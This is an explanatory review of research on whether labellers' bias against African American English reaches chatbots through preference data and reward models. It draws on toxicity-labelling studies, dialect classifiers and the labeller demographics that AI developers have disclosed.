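# Annotator Dialect Bias in Reward Models and Preference Training

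## What is the concern, and how could a labeller's view of dialect reach a chatbot?

Many Black Americans use African American English (AAE), in which "he be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school. A speaker of Standard American English (SAE), the mainstream variety that US schools teach, would say "he usually walks to school". The two sentences mean the same thing, and neither is ruder.

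In studies of toxicity labelling, people have marked harmless African American English (AAE) as offensive more often than comparable Standard American English, and classifiers trained on their labels have repeated the mistake. Chatbot developers also rely on human labels, but their labellers read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by how likely people are to choose them, and then use the scores to train the chatbot. The concern is that a labeller's low opinion of AAE could affect the reward model and, through it, a chatbot with millions of users.

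A reward model could learn to score African American English (AAE) low for reasons unrelated to labellers, so it is harder than it looks to tell whether labellers' views of dialect reach a chatbot.

### The grammar of AAE

Habitual *be*, as in the sentence above, marks a repeated action. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) looked for it and four other grammatical features in recorded interviews with AAE speakers. One of the others is copula omission, where a form of *to be* drops out ("she fun"). In negative concord, several negative words express a single negation ("I ain't doing nothing wrong"). AAE speakers may also leave the *-s* off a verb after *he* or *she* ("when he come down here").

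These features follow rules that a speaker can break. AAE speakers can drop *is* only where SAE speakers can shorten it to *'s*. "She at home" is grammatical in AAE because "she's at home" is grammatical in SAE, but "I don't know where he" is as wrong in AAE as "I don't know where he's" is in SAE. Likewise, "the kitten be napping" describes a habit, so a speaker wouldn't use it to mean only that the kitten is asleep right now. Russian also omits *to be* in the present tense and Spanish also uses multiple negatives, and people don't consider either an error.

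Linguists have held this view for decades. After the school board of Oakland, California, recognised AAE in December 1996 and met with public ridicule, the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described the variety as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". In Discover's *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, a linguist explained to general readers that the field describes how people talk and does not judge it. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on bias in language technology, notes that many people outside linguistics still regard AAE as "bad" English and its speakers as linguistically inadequate, and that schools and courts penalise speakers for it.

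Some African Americans don't speak AAE, and some AAE speakers aren't African American. SAE is even less clearly defined. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) follow the linguists who treat a "standard" language as an idealisation, modelled on writing, that no real community speaks. Names also vary between papers. AAE appears as African American Language (AAL) or African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and SAE as White Mainstream English (WME) or Mainstream American English (MAE).

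### From a choice between two answers to a chatbot

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to produce the answers people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) describe how this is usually done.

1. Developers take a prompt, such as a user's question.
2. They collect two candidate answers to it, usually from language models.
3. A labeller, typically a crowd worker, marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The result is a preference pair. With AI feedback, a language model does the labelling.
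4. The pairs train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers do not start it from nothing: they take an existing pretrained language model and retrain it for scoring.
5. The chatbot's own language model then practises writing answers, and training pushes it towards those that the reward model scores highly. Steps one to five together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the labelling.

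The fourth step usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. Write *x* for the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the answers and *r* for the reward model's score. Then

$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the leader about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that labellers actually made.

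Suppose two answers have the same meaning, but one is in AAE and the other is in SAE, and labellers pick the SAE answer 73% of the time. The scores that best fit these choices put the SAE answer one point higher. A reward model that learns these scores fits the labellers' choices as well as possible, so no measure of how well it predicts them will reveal a problem.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so training fixes only score differences within one prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question would leave the predicted choices unchanged. A user's question in AAE and the same question in SAE are two different prompts, and nothing in the training ties the scores under one to the scores under the other. For anyone auditing a reward model, a gap between an AAE answer and an SAE answer to the same prompt is therefore firmer evidence of a preference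 than a gap between scores under the two prompts.

How far does a one-point gap move the finished chatbot? Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the model that the fifth step aims at:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Here π_base is the probability the language model assigned to an answer before preference training, β sets how strongly the training shifts the model, and Z_x makes the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds in favour of the SAE answer by *e*, about 2.7. A model that already favoured SAE by ten to one would end at about 27 to one. Modest preferences can therefore have large effects on a model that already leaned the same way.

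Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The change in an answer's log-probability during training serves as its score, so researchers can audit a DPO model in much the same way as a reward model.

### Three routes to a reward model that disfavours AAE

Most obviously, labellers may mark AAE down. Mire and colleagues point out that people who do not speak AAE often perceive it as obscene or offensive, and that a subjective task leaves room for such attitudes. Labellers who think a good answer is in correct English, and who consider AAE incorrect, will reject AAE answers even without any hostility. A labeller may also misread a prompt in AAE and pick the answer that fits it worse.

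Labellers have fewer chances to penalise AAE in preference data than in toxicity labelling. People write AAE in tweets, so those who label tweets see it, but language models write most of the answers in preference data and seldom use AAE. If neither answer in a pair is in AAE, the labeller has no AAE answer to reject. Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about fifty AAE messages to reply to. The replies kept two of the messages' 63 distinctive AAE features, or 3%, compared with 78% for SAE. When De Timmerman and colleagues had two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, continue real AAE conversations, both used less AAE than the human speakers did.

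The second possibility is that the data hardly contain AAE at all. Mire and colleagues checked the dialect of RewardBench, a widely used test set assembled from several preference datasets, and found that its text aligned with SAE and had minimal AAE features. AAE is also scarce in the much larger text collections used to pretrain models. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of the open pretraining collections they examined, and less than 0.001% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages.

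It is hard to predict how a reward model will handle a dialect that was rare in its training data. One would expect it to pick the wrong answer more often when comparing AAE answers, with no consistent direction to the errors. It could also consistently penalise AAE, if it has learned to associate typing errors with poor answers and processes AAE like text full of typing errors. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) reports a result that makes this plausible. Across nine pretrained models, putting a text into AAE changed the gradient (the correction that the model would learn from the text) about as much as deleting 15% of its characters at random.

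The third route begins before any labelling. The pretrained model underneath the reward model may already disfavour AAE, and the reward model may inherit that bias. Christian and colleagues have the clearest evidence of such inheritance, though they studied words about values, not dialect. They trained reward models on identical preference data from two different starting points, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based ones favoured words about achievement and freedom. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off without closing. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and two models from outside the study, trained with a somewhat different method, still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000.

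Pretrained models predict AAE less well than SAE. Elle compared matched texts in nine models and found an average loss gap of 0.56 nats per token, which means that the models gave a typical AAE word fragment a little over half the probability they gave an SAE one. This gap does not by itself show prejudice, which would require evidence that a model attaches bad qualities to AAE or its speakers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models gave SAE continuations a higher probability than AAE ones, even after AAE text. The results were less uniform when the models had to choose between continuations. After AAE text, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose SAE 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time. The six models include finished products such as DeepSeek-R1, so pretraining alone may not explain the result.

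The second and third routes reinforce each other. Bradley-Terry training directly corrects only the preferences that the training pairs cover. If the answers in a pair never differ in dialect, the labels provide no evidence that dialect is irrelevant, and the pretrained model's associations with AAE may remain.

Experiments could separate the effects of labellers, missing data and inheritance from the pretrained model. To test the labellers, researchers could show them pairs of answers that differ only in dialect and count how often they choose each dialect. A better test would be to train two reward models from one pretrained model on the same pairs, with AAE speakers labelling for one and other people labelling for the other, and check whether the models' scores differ. To test for missing data, researchers could keep the pretrained model and the labellers the same and add pairs that contain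 AAE. To test for inheritance, they could hold the preference data fixed and swap the pretrained model, as Christian and colleagues did, then check whether the gap between dialects changes with the model.

Even with these designs, a gap that shrinks when the data improve does not prove that missing data caused it, because extra AAE pairs might offset a leaning that came from pretraining. An audit of finished reward models, however thorough, can establish only that a gap exists, since any of the three routes could produce one. Elle, who compared models at every stage but trained none, acknowledges the same limit on identifying where the disparities enter.

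### How researchers identify dialect

All of these experiments need a way to identify texts in AAE. For large collections, most researchers use a dialect classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built from Twitter data in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They took 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that carried a location and matched each to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They used the racial make-up of these areas to derive a rough demographic profile for each of 2.8 million users. Their model treats every tweet as a mixture of four vocabularies, one each for African American, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. It bases its initial estimate of the mixture on the author's neighbourhood, then adjusts it to fit the words in the tweet. It can therefore still classify a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood as SAE.

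The model learned without a description of AAE, which makes its agreement with linguistics impressive. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor tested 31 spellings that reflect known AAE pronunciations, such as *talmbout* for "talking about", and 30 of them were associated with the African American vocabulary. Habitual *be* was about twelve times as common in tweets by users the model aligned with that vocabulary as in tweets by white-aligned users.

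The classifier's main weakness is that it scores single words and ignores grammar, which causes errors on text from outside Twitter. Deas and colleagues ran it over C4, a large collection of web pages, and asked three AAE speakers with training in linguistics to check a sample of the texts it flagged. The checkers found AAE features in 44.7% of texts that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those that scored above 0.9. Many of the flagged pages were lists of search terms and the names of rappers. The estimates above of AAE in pretraining data come from the same classifier, so the true figures could well be even lower.

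*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) raises a different concern, that the words the classifier uses to infer AAE may also be ones labellers associate with abuse. A correlation between AAE scores and low ratings could then partly reflect swearing. The classifier is better suited to finding broad trends than to judging single texts.

Parallel texts avoid that problem. They give the same content in AAE and SAE, so a difference in score should come from dialect alone. They are hard to produce, though. People can rewrite texts by hand, and the largest set that Mire and colleagues used pairs 2,019 tweets by AAE writers with SAE rewrites. But tweets are unlike chatbot answers, and a human rewriter may change tone along with grammar. Elle found that these hand-made pairs score 0.92 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, while pairs made by a rule-based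 program score above 0.98. On this measure, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts average 0.41.

Programs can convert any text, including whole preference datasets, but the AAE they produce may not be what anyone would write. AAE speakers rated one converter's output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Language models may do better. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that AAE speakers rated a model's conversions 7.97 out of 10 for realism. One possible problem is that converted text uses dialect features too often. De Timmerman and colleagues sampled 100 five-turn stretches of real conversation, and 37 contained none of the five features they studied, so a program that applies its rules wherever they fit will use such features more often than most speakers do.

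Using rules to convert text into AAE could skew the results in either direction. A reward model might penalise converted text for sounding odd, which would exaggerate the bias against AAE. Conversion can also understate the bias. De Timmerman and colleagues cite an experiment on reasoning problems in which rule-converted AAE lowered language models' performance considerably less than AAE rewrites of the same problems by people.

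## What happened when people labelled African American English for toxicity?

The concern about preference labellers grew out of research on tweets. To build software that detects abuse, researchers had paid crowd workers to mark tweets as offensive, abusive or hateful. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran the dialect classifier over two widely used sets of these labelled tweets and found that the labels varied with dialect.

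### The labels, and the classifiers trained on them

The Davidson dataset, from 2017, has 24,783 tweets, and at least three workers labelled each one as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset, from 2018, has 99,996 tweets, and five workers labelled each one as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. In the Davidson data, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label, so it accounts for about 18% of the variation in that label. In the Founta data, it had a correlation of 0.35 with the "abusive" label.

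The hate speech labels correlated much less with dialect (−0.06 in the Davidson data and 0.14 in the Founta data). Workers mostly judged AAE tweets to be crude or rude rather than attacks on a group.

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and counted its false positives, the tweets it marked as toxic but workers had not. The Davidson-trained classifier labelled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in "white-aligned" English, the dialect classifier's nearest equivalent to SAE. The Founta-trained classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of SAE tweets. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the SAE tweets that workers had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2% of the AAE ones.

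These errors are measured against the workers' own labels, so they count as errors even if the workers judged every tweet correctly. The classifiers had learned to associate AAE words with toxic labels, so they labelled AAE tweets toxic that the workers themselves had found harmless. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The Davidson-trained classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on SAE tweets (87.5%), presumably because most AAE tweets in its data were labelled "offensive" and guessing "offensive" was usually right.

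The pattern also appeared in tweets that no worker had labelled. Across 56 million of these tweets, the Davidson-trained classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for SAE tweets. The Founta-trained classifier gave average probabilities of abuse of 24.6% for AAE and 11.4% for SAE. Another set of tweets came from 4,132 survey respondents who had stated their race, so this comparison did not depend on the dialect classifier. Tweets by African Americans had an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white respondents. One would expect a smaller gap here, since many African Americans tweet in SAE.

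In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Thomas Davidson, who had led the work on the 2017 dataset, and two co-authors audited it and four others: the Founta data and datasets from Waseem and Hovy, Waseem alone, and Golbeck and colleagues. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and tested each classifier on 1.1 million tweets by people whose wording was consistently AAE-like and 14.5 million by people whose wording was consistently SAE-like.

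| Training dataset | Tweets | Labellers | Label | AAE tweets with the label | SAE tweets with the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,849 | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | 6,909 | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | 24,783 | US crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | 20,360 | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
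| Founta | 91,951 | Crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Only one of the eleven labels in these datasets was applied significantly more often to SAE tweets than to AAE tweets. The Waseem and Hovy classifier labelled 0.3% of SAE tweets as racist, compared with 0.1% of AAE tweets. The ratio between AAE and SAE tweets was nearly as large with the activists' labels as with the crowd workers', so choosing labellers for their commitment to anti-racism did not prevent the gap.

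### Could the tweets themselves explain the gap?

These results don't prove that anyone misjudged a tweet, because the AAE tweets in these datasets may have contained more insults. Sap and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

It helps to split the gap in two. Write *L* for a toxicity label, *A* and *S* for the two dialects, and *c* for what a tweet says. Then

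$$P(L\mid A)-P(L\mid S)=\sum_c P(c\mid A)\,\big[P(L\mid c,A)-P(L\mid c,S)\big]+\sum_c \big[P(c\mid A)-P(c\mid S)\big]\,P(L\mid c,S)$$

Only the first sum is bias against the dialect. It covers tweets that say the same thing but get different labels because of their dialect. The second sum covers differences in what people tweeted about and how harshly, and the assumption in the footnote amounts to setting this sum to zero.

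That assumption is reasonable for Twitter as a whole but harder to defend for these datasets, because their makers went looking for abuse. The Davidson team searched for tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech vocabulary, and workers marked 77% of the resulting dataset as offensive. The Founta team started with a random sample and added tweets that had a negative tone and contained Hatebase terms. According to Davidson and colleagues, AAE is over-represented in the 2017 data because some listed words common among AAE speakers appeared on Twitter far more often than the other listed words. Such lists also include many irrelevant terms. If most AAE tweets entered the dataset through a swear word, and many SAE tweets through a listed word that is usually harmless, AAE would correlate with "offensive" even with fair labellers.

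The category itself could also be the problem. In the Davidson scheme, "offensive" covers any text that contains profanity, whether or not it does harm. A worker who applied this definition consistently would mark a friendly tweet with a swear word as offensive whether it was in AAE or SAE. If AAE speakers swear more often in friendly tweets, a larger share of those tweets would still be marked offensive, and retraining the workers wouldn't change that.

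To reduce the difference in content, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that shared a particular word, either "bitch" or the n-word spelled with a final *-a*, which African Americans typically use without hostility. Most of the gaps narrowed and a few reversed. The Davidson-trained classifier found hate speech in 57.8% of AAE tweets with the n-word and 64.5% of SAE ones, which is the direction one would hope for. It called almost every tweet with "bitch" offensive in both dialects. But one gap widened in the Founta-trained classifier, which found hate speech in 7.4% of AAE tweets with "bitch" and 2.7% of SAE ones.

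These two words cannot account for most of the original gap. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of SAE tweets, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Counting hate speech and offensive language together, the Davidson-trained classifier flagged 22.2% of AAE tweets and 8.4% of SAE tweets, a gap of nearly 14 points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, the two words would account for only a little over 3 of those points. The rest could come from other swear words, harmless features of AAE, or real differences in content. The authors acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in content.

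### What happened when labellers knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the information given to labellers. They drew 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta data, spread across dialects and toxicity categories, and recruited three groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The control group saw no information about dialect or race. The dialect-priming group saw each tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The race-priming group was asked to think about the author's likely race, given the dialect. For each tweet, five workers in each group said whether it offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

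When workers were asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, their average answer fell from 0.55 in the control group to 0.44 with either dialect or race priming. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with dialect priming and to 30.1% with race priming. The average answer for whether the tweets offended the workers themselves fell from 0.33 to 0.25 with race priming, but did not change significantly with dialect priming.

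This is better evidence than the correlations, because differences in content cannot explain it. If workers had already understood the tweets, naming the dialect should not have changed their ratings. Most likely, some of them had mistaken ordinary AAE for hostility and revised their view. But Sap and colleagues also suggest that workers who had just read about race may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. The results for dialect priming do not rule this out. Workers who learned that a tweet was friendly should have been less offended by it themselves, but they mainly changed their estimate of how other people would react.

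Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and the experiment had no reference group of AAE speakers. Without one, nobody can tell whether 0.44 is still too high or whether priming made some workers too lenient towards abusive tweets.

### Swear words or grammar?

A labeller could object to AAE's grammar or to its vocabulary, and the difference matters for chatbots, whose answers rarely contain swear words. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They used the Davidson and Founta data to train classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model, and applied them to 50,000 tweets that the dialect classifier had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. The Davidson-trained model classified 28.5% of the tweets as offensive.

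For about 6,000 tweets with swear words, the researchers substituted milder words of similar meaning. "Bitches" became "people", for instance, and "ass" became "butt".

| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson-trained, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson-trained, hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta-trained, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta-trained, hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% |

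The substitutions lowered the rate substantially, but 64% is still more than twice the rate for AAE tweets in general. Some of the excess is probably an artefact of the rewording, because only 78% of the 50 reworded tweets the researchers checked by hand had lost all their swear words and kept exactly the same meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and also found that removing swear words lowered the rates, but the size of the drop depended heavily on which replacements they chose.

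Harris and colleagues found little sign that the Davidson-trained classifier penalised AAE grammar, but their test could have missed a modest penalty. They searched a collection of AAE-like tweets for phrases typical of four kinds of AAE grammar, such as "finna" (about to), "he be" and "ain't nobody". The classifier labelled between 25.4% and 28.7% of the tweets in each group offensive, about the same as for the whole collection. The test therefore compared AAE tweets that had a listed phrase with AAE tweets that didn't, rather than comparing AAE sentences with SAE equivalents. The group for sentence structure, which includes multiple negation, had only 138 tweets.

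Even if the effect comes from swear words, it can still be about dialect, because a swear word can be part of AAE grammar. AAE speakers can use "his ass" as a pronoun, so that "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". When Sap and colleagues put both sentences into Perspective API, a toxicity scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, the AAE version scored 95% and the other 6%. The two sentences have the same content, so the difference in score falls entirely in the first sum of the equation above.

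Classifiers also don't treat all swearing alike. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite results from HateCheck, a 2021 set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. Four models handled harmless profanity like "great fucking idea" almost perfectly, but they were right only about 18% to 40% of the time on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, words that a community has taken back from those who used them as insults. The models had presumably seen plenty of friendly profanity in training but very few friendly slurs.

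If words like these are the main trigger, the bias may not carry over to preference labels at full strength. Two answers to a question about tax or cooking will seldom contain "his ass" or the n-word, and a labeller who objects to those words might not mind "she be working". But a labeller who expects good answers to be in "correct" English may penalise grammar that someone looking for abuse would ignore.

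### Which labellers mark AAE as toxic?

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) used two surveys of Americans to test whether white or prejudiced labellers produce the effect. In one, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist 15 hand-picked posts were. Five were in AAE, five were vulgar and five were anti-Black, with no overlap. Participants then answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard psychological scale of denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

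People who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist (a strong correlation of −0.57). They found the AAE posts more racist, as one would expect, but this correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. No belief or identity in the survey predicted how *offensive* people found the AAE posts. People who valued tradition rated the vulgar posts as more offensive (0.25), as did conservatives (0.17) and people who believe there is one correct way to use English (0.11).

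The other survey was closer to ordinary labelling work. It had 173 participants and 571 posts, and two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. The 270 AAE posts came from the Founta data and could include swear words and slurs. This time conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive (a regression coefficient of 0.14) and more racist (0.21), and people who valued tradition also found them more offensive (0.14). Racist beliefs were also associated with higher offensiveness ratings (0.13), but this narrowly missed significance. The largest effect was for AAE posts with the n-word, which conservatives rated as more racist (0.47). The associations with offensiveness appeared only when the AAE posts could contain swearing, so they may partly reflect attitudes to vulgarity.

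Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In the larger survey, the effect size was 0.14, below the usual threshold for a small effect. Only about 83 participants (13%) were Black, so a small difference could have gone undetected. The researchers also compared people by race, not by whether they spoke AAE. Still, the result does not support the idea that the 75% white pool in the priming experiment explains its ratings.

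Unfamiliarity with AAE may matter more than hostility to it. Davidson and colleagues report that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta data lived in Venezuela. These workers are less likely than US workers to have absorbed American attitudes to Black speech, but many could have learned that "ass" is rude without learning how AAE speakers use it. Their labels produced nearly the same gap as those of the US workers who labelled the Davidson data.

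### Toxicity classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The gap between dialects has persisted in newer tests. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) ran toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 SAE tweets. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE. For "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005, so the AAE score was about nine times as high. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless and did not control for content, so the old objection applies in full. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets pulls the average up. This is more consistent with the classifier penalising particular words than with it penalising all AAE.

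In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) partly controlled for content. They counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech in tweets, YouTube reviews and interview transcripts, and accounted for each text's grammar and the kinds of words in it. In most of the tools they tested, texts with more AAE expressions still got worse scores, though the effect was weaker in the interviews than online. In one example without swearing, Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24. Detoxify, an open classifier, gave them 0.03 and 0.76, and a version of Detoxify trained to reduce bias gave them 0.02 and 0.53. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it does not establish how common such cases are, but it does show that an unfamiliar spelling can be enough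 to raise a toxicity score.

Commercial services have similar trouble with the vocabulary. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five of them, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. All five tended to flag reclaimed slurs and harmless content about Black people, while missing hate speech without explicit terms. Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Platforms are replacing such tools with moderation systems built on language models.

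Most of the replacements handle reclaimed slurs somewhat better than Perspective did, but none handles them reliably. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested Perspective, four purpose-built moderation systems and four general language models on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post to be reclaimed or derogatory. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a system matches the community no more often than chance and 1 when it always matches. Over all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. On the n-word, only Llama 3, a general model, scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs as harmful. Its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, so posts are an unfair test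 of its overall quality, but a platform that used it on posts would get this result.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a study of emotion, comes closest to comparing AAE speakers with other labellers on the same material. Three African American AAE speakers and nine people who don't speak AAE labelled emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. The researchers used the AAE speakers' labels as the standard for tweets with many AAE features. SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, falsely detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few AAE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often on AAE as on other tweets, and it missed joy four times as often in AAE. One or two people set the standard for each AAE tweet, so the exact rates are uncertain.

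The human labels matched the stereotype less closely than the models' predictions did. AAE speakers reported nearly every emotion more often than the other labellers did, whatever the tweet's dialect. The exception was disgust in AAE tweets, which labellers who don't speak AAE reported more often. These labellers' labels and the models' predictions also depended more on swear words and the n-word than the AAE speakers' labels did.

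## Who labels preference data, and has the same bias been found in their choices?

There seems to be no published experiment in which people choose between an AAE answer and an SAE answer that say the same thing. We therefore have to infer whether preference labellers share the bias of toxicity labellers, based on who the preference labellers are and what they see when they label.

### What developers have disclosed about their labellers

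The fullest accounts of who labels preference data date from 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, collected about 160,000 comparisons, most of them from US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers typed a message to a language model, chose between two replies and continued the conversation. For the helpfulness data, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and chose the more harmful reply.

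*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of how companies document this work, describes Anthropic's labellers as 68% white. That figure covers only 28 "select" workers, who regularly received the high-priority tasks; 19 were white and one was Black. Anthropic also surveyed 115 general workers, who mainly tried to provoke the model, and 82% of them were white.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and 19 of them answered a survey. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that 22% of the respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Two respondents were Black, but the results don't show whether either was American.

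| Labellers | Survey responses | White | Black | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, select workers | 28 | 68% | 4% (1 person) | 71% |
| Anthropic, general workers | 115 | 82% | 9% (10 people) | 64% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 | 32% | 11% (2 people) | 89% |

Neither company reported which dialects its labellers spoke, but few of them can have spoken AAE. At an early stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data.

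The way the companies chose labellers could matter as much as race. Anthropic's researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well, so they picked their select workers by spot-checking the workers' writing. A worker who wrote to the model in AAE might have seemed a weaker writer to them. OpenAI tested whether candidates agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, and looked for about 75% agreement. If the researchers had mistaken an AAE text for a hostile one, a candidate who understood it would have scored lower. Neither paper reports that AAE affected selection, and it could have done so only if some of the material they checked was in AAE. OpenAI also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify, because it could not legally hire by demographic group. That question could have favoured people who knew AAE.

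Other developers acknowledged at the time that their labellers might not be typical of their users. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a paper on an earlier OpenAI project, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) describe their labellers as varied but "more likely to be White and American". *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the crowd workers who helped train Google's chatbot may not fully reflect its users.

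Companies have since disclosed much less. Chalkidis read the documentation for six model families, up to Anthropic's Claude 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and found labeller demographics only in the early papers. OpenAI has given no information about its labellers since InstructGPT. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says it uses several data-work platforms whose workers select preferred outputs, among other tasks, but it does not describe those workers. Google mentions considering racial and ethnic diversity for "certain" Gemini data projects, which may not include preference labelling. Chalkidis found no information about who the labellers were for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

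Any claim about the people who label data for recent chatbots extrapolates from 162 survey responses from 2022. That extrapolation is unreliable because journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource much of this work to poorer countries, and language models now do some of the labelling.

### Do groups of raters judge chatbots differently?

Two public datasets record who gave each rating. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe the larger one in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to match the census in Britain and the US. In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They opened each conversation with a prompt, then rated up to four answers from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Their profiles include ethnicity and English proficiency, but not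 dialect.

Groups ranked the models somewhat differently. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Rankings based on only 100 people were noisy, so chance may explain some of these differences.

A simulation by Kirk and colleagues bears more directly on who should do the labelling. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the US sample, took the model that those 100 rated highest, and calculated how well it would suit everyone else. When all 100 were white, average satisfaction across the US sample was slightly higher than when the 100 were representative, but non-white participants were less satisfied.

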